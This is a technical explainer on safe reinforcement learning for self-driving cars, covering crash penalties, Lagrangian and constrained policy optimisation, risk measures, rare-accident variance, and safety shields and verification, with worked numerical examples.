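An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the car crashes, but researchers have often chosen the penalty badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. In seven of the nine where they could make the comparison, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stays parked.

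The same scores can be used to calculate how often a car can crash and still score higher than one that stays parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 90. Driving then scores higher than parking if the car completes more than nine trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long and the crash happens halfway through one, the threshold is one crash every 95 km. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for all nine reward functions, one of which came from a racing game. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score higher than a parked car.

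The penalties are this lenient because a policy that still drives badly may learn not to move at all if crashes are penalised too heavily. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox's team had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they liked the resulting behaviour. A reward tuned this way may work only in the situations the designers tested. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits as well as results. One, for instance, penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that designers paid too little attention to the problem.

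With a constraint, designers don't have to choose the penalty, because the limit can come from accident statistics or the law. They can still define the cost or the reward badly. If the cost counts only the car's own collisions, stopping in a freeway lane adds nothing to it, even if other cars crash as a result. If every crash counts as 1, a scraped bumper is treated the same as a death. And since a parked car meets any crash limit, the reward still has to encourage driving without creating loopholes, such as letting a car earn points for progress by going in circles.

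### A price that adjusts itself

According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning that does without a model of the surroundings. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which deals with motion planning for cars, also describes them as the most commonly used way to handle constraints. They bring the penalty back but calculate its size during training. They combine reward and cost in one expression,

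*L*(π, λ) = *V*(π) − λ(*J*(π) − *d*),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a crash in units of reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy drives a batch of simulated trips, and the program measures the average reward and the average cost *J*.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. The program updates the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J* − *d*)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

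The price rises while the car exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below. It never becomes negative, since that would reward crashing.

With a lenient limit of 0.01 crashes per trip, η = 1,000 and the crash penalty λ starting at 0, four successive batches with 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.004 crashes per trip move λ to 40, 60, 60 and then 54. λ is at its highest just when the crash rate gets back to the limit, so the policy goes on becoming more cautious than it needs to be. As λ falls, the policy becomes less cautious, and the crash rate rises past the limit again when λ is at its lowest.

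*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings in simulated robots by making the penalty weight also depend on the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that swings and frequent violations persist with both the original update and this improved one. Its method estimates how the changing policy disturbs the cost and corrects for it. The method also starts with a limit equal to the current cost and gradually tightens it to *d*, so it deliberately permits violations early on. It reduced the rate of violations on standard simulated tasks by up to 74 per cent, so at least about a quarter remained.

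The theoretical results mostly concern the end of training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with the right λ, the best value of *L* equals the highest reward obtainable within the limit. The result holds for a general class of policies, and approximately for neural networks that are flexible enough, but it does not guarantee that training will find the solution. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) guarantees convergence to the optimal policy only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Proofs of convergence have also relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy, as Stooke and colleagues point out, so many policies during training may break the limit. The method therefore guarantees nothing until training ends, and even then it guarantees, in the ideal case, only that average harm stays within the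 limit over the kinds of trip the policy trained on.

Finding the right penalty for breaking a constraint does not always lead to a single sensible policy, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that finding it seems to be all that makes a constrained problem harder than an ordinary one. Suppose a car can drive only briskly, earning 10 points per trip with 3 crashes per 10,000 trips, or timidly, earning 4 points with none. The limit is 1 crash per 10,000 trips. With a penalty of 20,000 points per crash, both styles score 4. If the penalty is slightly lower, training produces the brisk style, which breaks the limit, and if it is slightly higher, training produces the timid one. The best policy within the limit is to drive briskly on a random third of trips, which earns 6 points on average. An authority might well ask why the car should drive at three times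 the permitted crash rate on those trips.

The zero duality gap also depends on knowing how the world behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the policy has to allow for the worst case. The gap disappears only if the range shrinks to a single value. Developers who train a car in a simulator face similar uncertainty because they know only roughly how often a real driver will refuse to make room.

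### Small steps within the budget

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced CPO, a method meant to keep every policy during training within the limit *d*, not just the last one. CPO changes the policy only slightly at each update. It uses trips driven by the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies, then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within *d*. Policies count as similar if their action probabilities differ, on average, by no more than δ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the current policy has exceeded the limit and no similar policy would meet it, the next update only reduces the cost.

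The estimates can be wrong because the new policy will get into somewhat different situations from the old one. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error. After each regular update,

*J*(new policy) ≤ *d* + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400ε. If the new policy raises the probability of a crash by 0.5 in even one state, ε is about 0.5, and the formula allows 700 more crashes per trip than the limit. Reducing this excess to one crash per 10,000 trips would require a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the policy would hardly change. The guarantee also assumes exact averages, whereas the working algorithm uses samples and simplified formulas.

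CPO did much better in experiments than this calculation suggests. It kept the cost close to the limit when simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples without touching bombs. A Lagrangian method overshot the limit when a four-legged robot learned to run. Fixed penalties were worse still. With a penalty factor of 1, the same robot incurred massive costs, and with a factor of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

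Later comparisons favour CPO less. Stooke and colleagues cite tests in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO tended to give up safety for reward in complex tasks. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the safety guarantees of dozens of algorithms, but none for CPO or the usual Lagrangian algorithms, either during training or after it. A few other algorithms for the same problem have proofs of safety both during and after training, but these proofs often need restrictive assumptions, such as a starting policy that already meets the limit.

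### Two cars with the same crash rate

Suppose the limit is one crash per 10,000 trips. Car A crashes in 0.01 per cent of its trips, whatever the conditions. Car B crashes only on rainy nights, which make up 1 per cent of its trips, and it crashes in 1 per cent of those. One per cent of 1 per cent is 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000, so both cars meet the limit exactly.

| Crashes per 10,000 trips | Car A | Car B |
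|---|---|---|
| All trips | 1 | 1 |
| Rainy nights | 1 | 100 |
| All other trips | 1 | 0 |
| All trips, if 5 per cent are on rainy nights | 1 | 5 |

The European rules require safety in each scenario as well as overall, so an authority could not approve Car B for all conditions. Human drivers crash on far fewer than one rainy night in a hundred. American drivers have roughly one reported crash per 100,000 five-mile trips, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. The budget is about ten times too high by that standard, even for Car A, but a tighter budget could still hide the same kind of weakness.

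Car B could still be the better candidate. If it can detect rainy nights and the maker excludes them from its operational design domain, it has no crashes on the other 99 per cent of trips. No such restriction would improve Car A. But the authority would need to know when the crashes happen. A few crashes are enough to reveal the pattern, since the chance that two crashes of Car A would both happen on rainy nights is only 1 in 10,000. However, a test of 10,000 trips produces only one crash on average.

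The average also depends on the mix of trips. If rainy nights make up 5 per cent of trips in November, Car B's average is five times its limit, though its policy has not changed. If they make up only 0.1 per cent of trips in the simulator, Car B appears ten times safer than required. A Lagrangian method would then reduce the penalty for crashes, and the policy could allow riskier driving on other trips until the average reached the limit.

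Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, measured a similar effect in a simulated delivery vehicle trained with penalties. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions. It met all three requirements in 500 tests from random starting points, reaching the goal on 60.8 per cent of missions, spending 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and colliding on 5.4 per cent of missions. In 250 tests that began close to the obstacle, it reached the goal on only 57.6 per cent of missions and spent 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. Chance could easily explain the shortfall in successful missions, but the time in unsafe zones rose by half.

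Developers could give rainy nights a separate harm measure and limit, provided they think of rainy nights beforehand. Each added condition also leaves fewer crashes to learn from in each. Alternatively, a second network could set a separate penalty weight for each state, so that a crash could carry a larger penalty in rain than in sunshine. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the penalty weight fluctuate even more and that the network can set it too high for safe states close to dangerous ones. The paper proposes a more stable way to train the second network.

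### Averages over the worst outcomes

Other methods limit the bad outcomes instead of the overall average. Let *Z* be the total cost of a trip. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, define the value at risk at level α as the smallest *z* for which *Z* ≤ *z* has a probability of at least α. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst 1 − α of trips. It equals the smallest value, over all numbers ν, of

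ν + E[max(0, *Z* − ν)] / (1 − α).

Training can adjust ν along with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ. A chance constraint, which is simpler, limits the probability that *Z* reaches a chosen level.

CVaR is useful when some crashes are much worse than others. Suppose one car scrapes 100 bumpers in 10,000 trips, each with a harm score of 1, while another has a single crash in 10,000 trips, with a harm score of 100. Both average 0.01 per trip. Over the worst 0.1 per cent of trips, however, the first car averages 1 and the second averages 10.

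CVaR does not distinguish Car A from Car B. If every crash counts as a loss of 1, the worst 100 trips out of 10,000 include one crash for either car, so the CVaR at the 99 per cent level is 0.01 for both. CVaR ranks trips by outcome, but an authority worried about rainy nights needs to rank conditions by crash probability. The average crash probability in the worst 1 per cent of conditions is 0.0001 for Car A and 0.01 for Car B.

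Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, which no slightly different policy can beat, though a very different one might. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, trips of limited length, and at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit. It does not cover the policies tried during training. They tested the algorithms on a stopping problem and on online advertising.

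*Sauté RL* (2022) aims to keep the total cost of every trip within the budget with probability one. The state includes the remaining budget, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. In a task where a simulated robot car drives past hazards to a goal, the average cost during training was 19.9 without any constraint, 16.8 with CPO, 16.7 with a Lagrangian method, 1.0 with a CVaR method and 0.2 with Sauté. The CVaR method's 99th percentile was 39, despite its low average. Sauté's 99th percentile was 0, so at most 1 per cent of runs had any cost, but those runs must have averaged at least 22. According to Wachi and colleagues, Sauté's guarantee applies only after training has converged.

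### Accidents too rare to learn from

All these methods have to learn from crashes, which become rarer as the car improves. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua worked out the consequences in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), a year before they published RSS. Suppose a car is learning to overtake and has an accident with probability *p*. Its return *R*, the total reward for a trip, is −*r* if there is an accident and between −1 and 1 otherwise.

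Accidents lower the expected return by *pr*, which must outweigh whatever a reckless policy gains by completing more overtaking manoeuvres. The penalty *r* must therefore be much larger than 1/*p*. But the variance of the return is E[*R*²] − E[*R*]². Accidents alone contribute *pr*² to the first term, and E[*R*] cannot be further from zero than *pr* + 1 − *p*. So

Var(*R*) ≥ *pr*² − (*pr* + 1 − *p*)².

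If the penalty is *r* = *k*/*p*, the first term is *k*²/*p* and the second is less than (*k* + 1)². For small *p* the variance is therefore about *k*²/*p*, so it grows tenfold if accidents become ten times rarer.

With *p* = 1/10,000 and *k* = 10, the penalty is 100,000 and the variance is about a million. The standard error of an average over *n* trips is √(Var/*n*), so measuring the average return to within 0.1 takes 100 million trips. It takes ten trillion if the accident probability is one in a billion, the figure Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors use. Training also requires estimating which change to the policy would improve the return, which is harder than estimating the return itself. Researchers usually reduce such noise by subtracting a typical return, called a baseline, from each result, but here the baseline is just as hard to estimate. Whatever the algorithm, it takes 1/*p* trips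 on average to see a single accident.

Rare crashes still make training noisy when they have a separate limit. Once λ is high enough to deter them, the reward minus λ times the crash count varies as much as before. λ is noisy too. If the limit is one crash per 10,000 trips and the car's true crash rate is exactly at that limit, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 trips have no crash, and λ falls slightly after each. A batch with one crash has ten times the permitted rate, so λ jumps. Using CVaR makes the shortage of crash data worse because the risk estimate then depends on only the worst few trips.

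Later methods mostly base the cost on something more frequent than crashes. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost an estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, so the system also learns from near misses. A car could similarly incur a cost whenever it follows another more closely than the RSS distance. The limit then applies to the warning sign, and developers must separately determine how closely it is related to crashes. Simulators that concentrate dangerous encounters also help.

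Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors reduced another source of variance by splitting decisions into levels. A merge takes about 250 steps at ten decisions a second, but once the car has decided to change lanes, it can learn how to treat each nearby vehicle from episodes of 20 to 30 steps. They concluded that hard limits to prevent accidents must come from outside the learning process. The learned policy therefore chooses only a target speed, a position on the road and which vehicles to give way to. A conventional planner then looks for a path that fits these choices without leaving the road or coming too close to another vehicle's predicted path. If the planner prevents every accident, the return stays between −1 and 1 and its variance cannot exceed 1. Safety then depends on the planner's limits and on how well it predicts what other vehicles will do. They showed the system handling a junction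 where traffic merges from both sides, but the software was proprietary, so others could not use it to repeat the experiment.

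## Hard limits on actions: shields and provably safe reinforcement learning

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors placed a planner after their learned policy to reject any path that came too close to another vehicle. Provably safe reinforcement learning makes this kind of check a strict rule. During both training and use, a filter called a shield allows an action only if a computer has first verified that it is safe.

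Krasowski and colleagues contrast this with two weaker kinds of safe reinforcement learning. Under soft constraints, which include limits on average harm, the policy may try any action and gradually learns to prefer safe ones. Under probabilistic guarantees, a model estimates how likely an action is to be safe, and an unsafe one occasionally gets through. The strict kind requires more knowledge in advance, because the computer needs a model that predicts danger in order to reject a dangerous action before it is tried. A policy under soft constraints can learn from its crashes without any model of the vehicle or the traffic. Applying the rule during training matters most when a policy trains in a physical vehicle, since a crash in a simulator hurts nobody.

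### Why one safe action leads to another

A state can meet the specification and still be hopeless. A car driving at 20 m/s only 2 metres behind another has not hit anything, but if the driver in front brakes hard, it will. The shield therefore has to check what the car can still do after the next action. Krasowski and colleagues write φ(*s*, *a*) = 1 if action *a* is verified as safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. An action counts as verified only if every state *s*′ that could follow it

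- meets the specification, and
- has at least one verified action of its own.

The model that determines which states could follow must be conformant, meaning that its predictions include everything the real vehicle and its surroundings can do. The model can be much simpler than reality as long as it errs by including too much. For example, it can be enough to assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², without predicting what its driver will do.

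A short induction proves that the car always has a safe next action. The car starts in a state that has a verified action, and takes it. The conformant model covers whatever happens next, so the new state meets the specification and also has a verified action. The same argument applies at each later step until the trip ends.

This definition seems to require looking ahead for ever, but a fallback makes that unnecessary. Take the two cars from the following-distance example, both travelling at 20 m/s, where the rear car can brake at *b* = 6 m/s² and the front car at no more than *c* = 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes fully at once, it avoids a collision as long as the gap is at least

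*v*² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*c*) = 33.3 − 25 = 8.3 metres.

The states that satisfy this condition, for all combinations of the two speeds, form an *invariant set*, because a car inside the set can stay there by braking. Full braking is therefore a verified action in each of these states. To verify any other action, the computer only has to show that the car will still be in the set at the next decision.

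If the car decides every half second and its brakes respond immediately, this check requires the same 22-metre gap as the RSS formula before the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second. A gap of 18.3 metres is enough if the car holds its speed, and 8.3 metres is enough if it brakes fully.

The shield's check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. A shield that rejected everything except braking would satisfy the proof but prevent the car from driving anywhere.

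### How a computer verifies an action

In their own experiments, Krasowski and colleagues calculated an invariant set beforehand and described it by its flat sides, as the states *s* with *Cs* ≤ *q*. For each proposed action, the program then calculates a *reachable set*, which encloses every state that could follow within one time step. This set has a simple symmetrical shape, with a centre *c* and extensions in several directions, the columns of a matrix *G*. It lies inside the invariant set if

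*Cc* + |*CG*|**1** ≤ *q*,

where **1** is a column of ones. The left-hand side measures how far the reachable set extends towards each flat side. The calculation takes a few matrix multiplications, but converting the invariant set into flat sides becomes too expensive when there are many state variables.

A car in traffic can't store an invariant set for every possible arrangement of vehicles, so it has to predict further ahead. The computer calculates the states that could follow if the car carries out the proposed action and then a fallback that brings it to a standstill in a suitable place. If none of these states breaks the specification, the car can take the action, and the fallback is verified too. If the computer finds no verified action at the next decision, the car carries out that fallback.

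*Control barrier functions* turn the safe set into a direct limit on the command. Such a function, *h*, is positive inside the set and zero on its border. In a simple form, the condition on every action is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ*h*,

with a positive constant κ. The value of *h* can then shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the car never leaves the set. In the following example, let *h* be the distance to spare, which at a gap of 21 metres is 21 − 8.3 = 12.7 metres. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², *h* falls at a rate of *v*(1 + *a*/*b*), where *a* is the acceleration of the rear car, and the condition becomes

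*a* ≤ *b*(κ*h*/*v* − 1).

With κ = 2 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 1.6 m/s², but with κ = 1 it must brake at 2.2 m/s². Once there is no distance to spare, the formula requires full braking for any κ. The calculation is very fast, but it needs a suitable *h*, which Krasowski and colleagues describe as difficult to find, especially when obstacles move.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis can handle safe sets of any shape, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and it becomes impractical above four. Following one car takes three variables, the gap and two speeds, so adding a second vehicle in the next lane would exceed the limit. Set-based methods, like the one in the benchmark, work only with certain shapes, but for most types of set the computation grows much more slowly.

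A computer can also construct the whole shield from a formula in temporal logic, as Alshiekh and colleagues did in 2018 in one of the earliest works on provably safe reinforcement learning. It first translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that every formula in linear temporal logic, the basic version, has such a translation. For the earlier rule that a car must restore the safe gap within three seconds after another car cuts in, the automaton starts a timer when the other car cuts in, resets it when the gap is large enough, and enters a failure state if the timer reaches three seconds. If the description of the traffic includes the automaton's state, breaking the rule means reaching a forbidden state.

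A shield that blocks forbidden states can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected after a finite time. It cannot enforce "the car eventually reaches its destination", because a car that has not arrived may still do so.

The computer then solves a game between the controller, which picks actions, and the surroundings, which are assumed to produce the worst possible result. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes this standard method. For example, a car moving towards a wall on a row of squares might travel up to three squares per step and be able to change its speed by one before each step. The computer first marks every state in which the car will hit the wall on the next step whatever it does, such as a speed of 2 with no squares left. It then marks every state in which each action could lead to a marked state. A speed of 3 with two squares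 left is one of these, because even braking uses up both squares and leaves the car at the wall with a speed of 2. The computer repeats this second step until a round adds no new marks, and the states still unmarked are safe.

The shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. With five squares left and a speed of 2, for example, it lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) state two guarantees that make such classical shields attractive in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes). The system never reaches a forbidden state, whatever the policy proposes, and the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. However, Krasowski and colleagues report that Alshiekh's construction is practical only for a small number of discrete states, because the computation it requires grows exponentially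 with that number.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

A shield can deal with an unverified action in three ways. In *replacement*, it executes a different, verified action. In *projection*, it executes the verified action closest to the proposed one. In *masking*, it gives the policy the set of verified actions before the policy selects one.

Suppose the policy always wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², the most the car can do, while both cars travel at 20 m/s. At a gap of 24 metres the proposal passes. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² during the next half second, the gap will shrink to 22.75 metres and the rear car will need 20.75. At 21 metres the same proposal fails, because the gap would shrink to 19.75 metres. To find the strongest acceleration that still passes, set the required distance equal to the gap:

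10 + 0.125*a* + (20 + 0.5*a*)² / 12 − 25 = 21, so *a* ≈ 1.46 m/s².

| Gap | Replacement by the fallback | Projection | Masking offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | accelerate at 2 m/s² | anything from full braking to +2 m/s² |
| 21 m | brake at 6 m/s² | accelerate at 1.46 m/s² | full braking to +1.46 m/s² |
| 15 m | brake at 6 m/s² | brake at 1.9 m/s² | full braking to −1.9 m/s² |

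Replacement by the fallback needs only one verified action, so it takes the least computation, and in complex traffic it may be the only form that can run in time. It looks crude in this table, since a slightly excessive proposal causes an emergency stop for half a second. If the shield knows the whole range of verified actions, it can instead pick one at random. In Alshiekh's version, the policy submits a ranked list and the shield executes the highest-ranked action that passes.

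Neither the fallback nor a random choice takes the purpose of the trip into account. If the policy keeps proposing to drive into a parked van and the shield keeps braking, the car never gets past the van. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the replacement by looking ahead. Whenever the policy's plan fails the safety check within the next few steps, the program simulates what would happen from there with the shield active, updates its estimates of how much reward each action would bring, and picks a promising one. The shield still checks that action, so the safety guarantee remains. In grid worlds (simulated floors of squares), even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best route. Jin and colleagues' argument that the method finds the best action holds only if nothing else in the surroundings moves,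 so it does not apply to traffic.

Projection changes the current action least but tends to cause more interference soon afterwards. If the car accelerates at 1.46 m/s² from a gap of 21 metres and the front car holds its speed, half a second later the car must brake at 0.2 m/s² or harder to pass the check. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left very little choice of action. Small rounding errors also sometimes made the search for the closest action fail, so they recommend projection only to engineers who already have a suitable barrier function or planner. They suggest that future versions leave a margin inside the border.

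Masking is simple when the policy chooses from a short list. If the car can brake at 6 or 3 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 1 or 2 m/s², then at a gap of 21 metres the shield removes the 2 m/s² option and scales up the other probabilities to sum to 1. Masking is harder when the policy chooses from a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the whole range of actions to fit the verified range, but their method requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. For a car that can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², the midpoint is −2 m/s². To exclude accelerations above 1.46 m/s², the shield would also have to exclude braking harder than 5.46 m/s². At gaps below 14.8 metres, the midpoint itself is unsafe, so the method leaves the car with no permitted action, although harder braking would still avoid a crash.

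### What policies learn behind a shield

A shield also changes the data from which a policy learns. If the policy proposes to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, developers have to choose which action the training program credits with the result. The program can record the proposal, the braking or both. It can also record the proposal and subtract a penalty from the reward for the intervention.

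Krasowski and colleagues compared these options, and the three forms of shield, on two standard control tasks. The first was to balance a pendulum upright. The second was to keep a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) hovering at a point despite random disturbances of limited strength. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, so the task had six state variables and two actions. The researchers trained five common reinforcement learning algorithms from ten random starting points each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

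No shielded policy left the safe set during or after training. The proof already guaranteed this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program implemented the mathematics correctly. The policies' performance was less predictable. The table gives results for the quadrotor after training, where rewards closer to zero are better. In the shielded runs, the policies received a penalty when the shield intervened, and the replacement method picked a verified action at random.

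| Algorithm | Violation rate, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, replacement | Reward, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| PPO, list of actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

Without a shield, three of these four algorithms were almost always outside the safe set, even after training. The version of PPO that chose its actions from a list learned to stay inside the set on its own, and adding a shield with replacement did not reduce its reward. Replacement did best on average across all five algorithms. Masking gave the best result of any shield for TD3 (−0.16) but one of the worst for PPO with continuous actions (−0.43).

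On average, the penalty improved the reward and made interventions rarer. For PPO with continuous actions and random replacement, the shield intervened in 23 per cent of steps without the penalty and 10 per cent with it, and the reward rose from −0.39 to −0.28. For TD3, the penalty made little difference. Recording the shield's action instead of the agent's proposed action helped when the shield used projection but harmed learning when it used replacement, particularly for PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy.

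These results give little evidence of how much a shield would reduce a car's performance. The quadrotor is rewarded for staying near a point inside the safe set, so a shield that keeps it in that set also helps it succeed. A car is rewarded for making progress, and a shield slows it down. Krasowski and colleagues cite few comparisons from driving, and the results conflict. In one, agents controlling the distance to the car in front learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another, masking made agents worse at reaching the destination, but the masked policy had only three actions to choose from.

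### A simple guard around an untrusted controller

Engineers built guards of this kind long before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can fully verify. The complex controller stays in charge as long as the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the region where it can still recover. Heck and colleagues describe shields as a counterpart to this design.

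The standards body ASTM International adopted the idea for aviation in its standard F3269, first published in 2017. The standard covers unmanned aircraft with software functions too complex to certify in the usual way, and describes how to limit their behaviour using monitors and recovery functions developed to a recognised level of assurance. The 2021 revision uses the term *run-time assurance*, because the evidence of safety comes partly from checks during flight.

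Unlike a Simplex design, provably safe reinforcement learning trains the policy with the guard in place, so the policy can learn to avoid triggering it. A Simplex monitor also usually hands all control to the fallback, while projection and masking leave the policy in charge within limits. Both designs appeal to assessors because the proof covers the shield, the fallback and the model, and makes no assumption about the network. The proof therefore remains valid when the maker retrains the policy, unlike a proof about the network itself.

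### Verifying the finished network

The alternative is to train the network first and then prove that it behaves safely. Verification tools do this by passing a range of inputs through the network at once and calculating limits on the outputs. If the limits exclude every unsafe command, the network is safe for all inputs in that range, including untested ones.

The limits are usually wider than the true range. Suppose two neurons both output the same number *x*, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates a range of −1 to 1. Better tools express their limits in terms of the network's original inputs, which removes this error, but others arise wherever a neuron responds non-linearly. Errors also accumulate over time, because each command affects the network's next input. After enough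 steps, the calculated region can grow so large that it includes a crash the real car would never have.

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) put the practical limit for such guarantees at controllers with a few hundred neurons, while the planners they wanted to verify often contain millions. Statistical methods can handle much larger networks, but their guarantees are weaker and may fail when conditions change.

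To get round this, they leave the large planner unverified. They take a path it has proposed and train a small network, with no more than 100 neurons, to keep the robot on it. The tool then calculates every state the robot could reach while following that path, from a range of starting points and under limited disturbances. They store the paths that pass this check in a library, and the robot then follows the verified paths closest to those the planner proposes. The method worked with several kinds of planner, including vision-language models, in simulations and on a small wheeled robot.

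The result is close to a shield, since an untrusted network proposes and a simple verified component determines what happens. A library suits a room with fixed obstacles better than it suits traffic, because other road users will seldom repeat a situation that the engineers have verified in advance. For a large driving network, a shield that checks each action as the situation arises is currently the more realistic route to a strict guarantee.

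### Relaxing the assumptions

Classical shields assume a correct model, and some researchers have tried to weaken this assumption. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer added a monitor that checks whether events so far agree with the model, but their guarantee still required the initial model to be correct. In 2019, they required only that one of several candidate models be correct throughout. They tested both versions on keeping a distance from the car in front. Three papers from 2026 each relax a different assumption.

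A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a forbidden state, however small the probability. If tyres can burst at any speed, the shield may block almost every action. Heck and colleagues allow the system to reach a forbidden state with a probability of up to ν, and prove that no shield can then keep both classical guarantees.

This is because a shield can monitor only the trip the car is making. Suppose half of all trips pass junction A and half pass junction B, and at either one the policy can take a risk that causes a crash 2 times in 10,000. The limit is 1 crash per 10,000 trips. A policy that takes the risk at only one junction is within the limit, but one that takes it at both has twice the permitted crash rate. When the car reaches A and proposes the risky action, the shield can't determine what the policy would have done at B. Blocking the action may interfere with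 a safe policy, but allowing it at both junctions permits an unsafe one.

Heck and colleagues decide in advance where the shield will allow risk. For example, it might allow the risk at A and never at B, in which case allowing anything more would make it unsafe. The shield can start out strict and add permissions in response to the actions the policy proposes, but only between trips, because adding them during a trip can let unsafe policies through.

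In a simulated drone delivery with a 20 per cent limit on the chance of reaching a forbidden state, an unshielded policy reached one in 91 per cent of runs. The classical shield allowed 16 per cent of the policy's choices. The new shield allowed 73 per cent, and the policy reached a forbidden state in just under 20 per cent of runs. But with a limit of 1 per cent, the new shield allowed no more choices than the classical one. No authority would accept even 1 crash in 100 trips, so the new shield may add little freedom at the limits driving would require. The method also requires exact knowledge of every probability in the model.

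In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) remove the need to know the probabilities of each action's outcomes in advance. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and calculate a range for each probability, with 95 per cent confidence that every range contains the true value. The shield then assumes the worst values within these ranges.

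Their shield also avoids the problem of the two junctions by requiring the policy to specify how it will divide the permitted risk. While it is still uncertain which junction the car will pass, the policy could assign 2 crashes in 10,000 to A and none to B, which averages to the limit of 1 in 10,000. The shield then enforces that division. With this extra step, the shield need not exclude any policy that is safe for all values within the ranges.

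In tests on a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, these shields met their safety limits. With few samples, shields that treated the measured frequencies as exact often broke the limits, and the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

Scarce data would be a severe problem for driving. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Even if none of 20,000 samples contains a crash, their formula still allows a crash probability of about 1.8 in 10,000 for that action in that state, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can exclude events they know are physically impossible without any samples.

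Shields usually check one state at a time, so engineers who want to limit speed, braking or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) must add these quantities to the state by hand. Cano and colleagues calculate them from successive positions. If a car occupies squares 0, 3 and 5 at successive moments, its speeds were 3 and 2 and its acceleration was −1. The shield needs to store one past state to limit speed, two to limit acceleration and three to limit jerk, and they prove that no shield can do this with fewer. To save computing time, their program first rules out everything that breaks the speed limit, then checks acceleration and jerk only in what remains.

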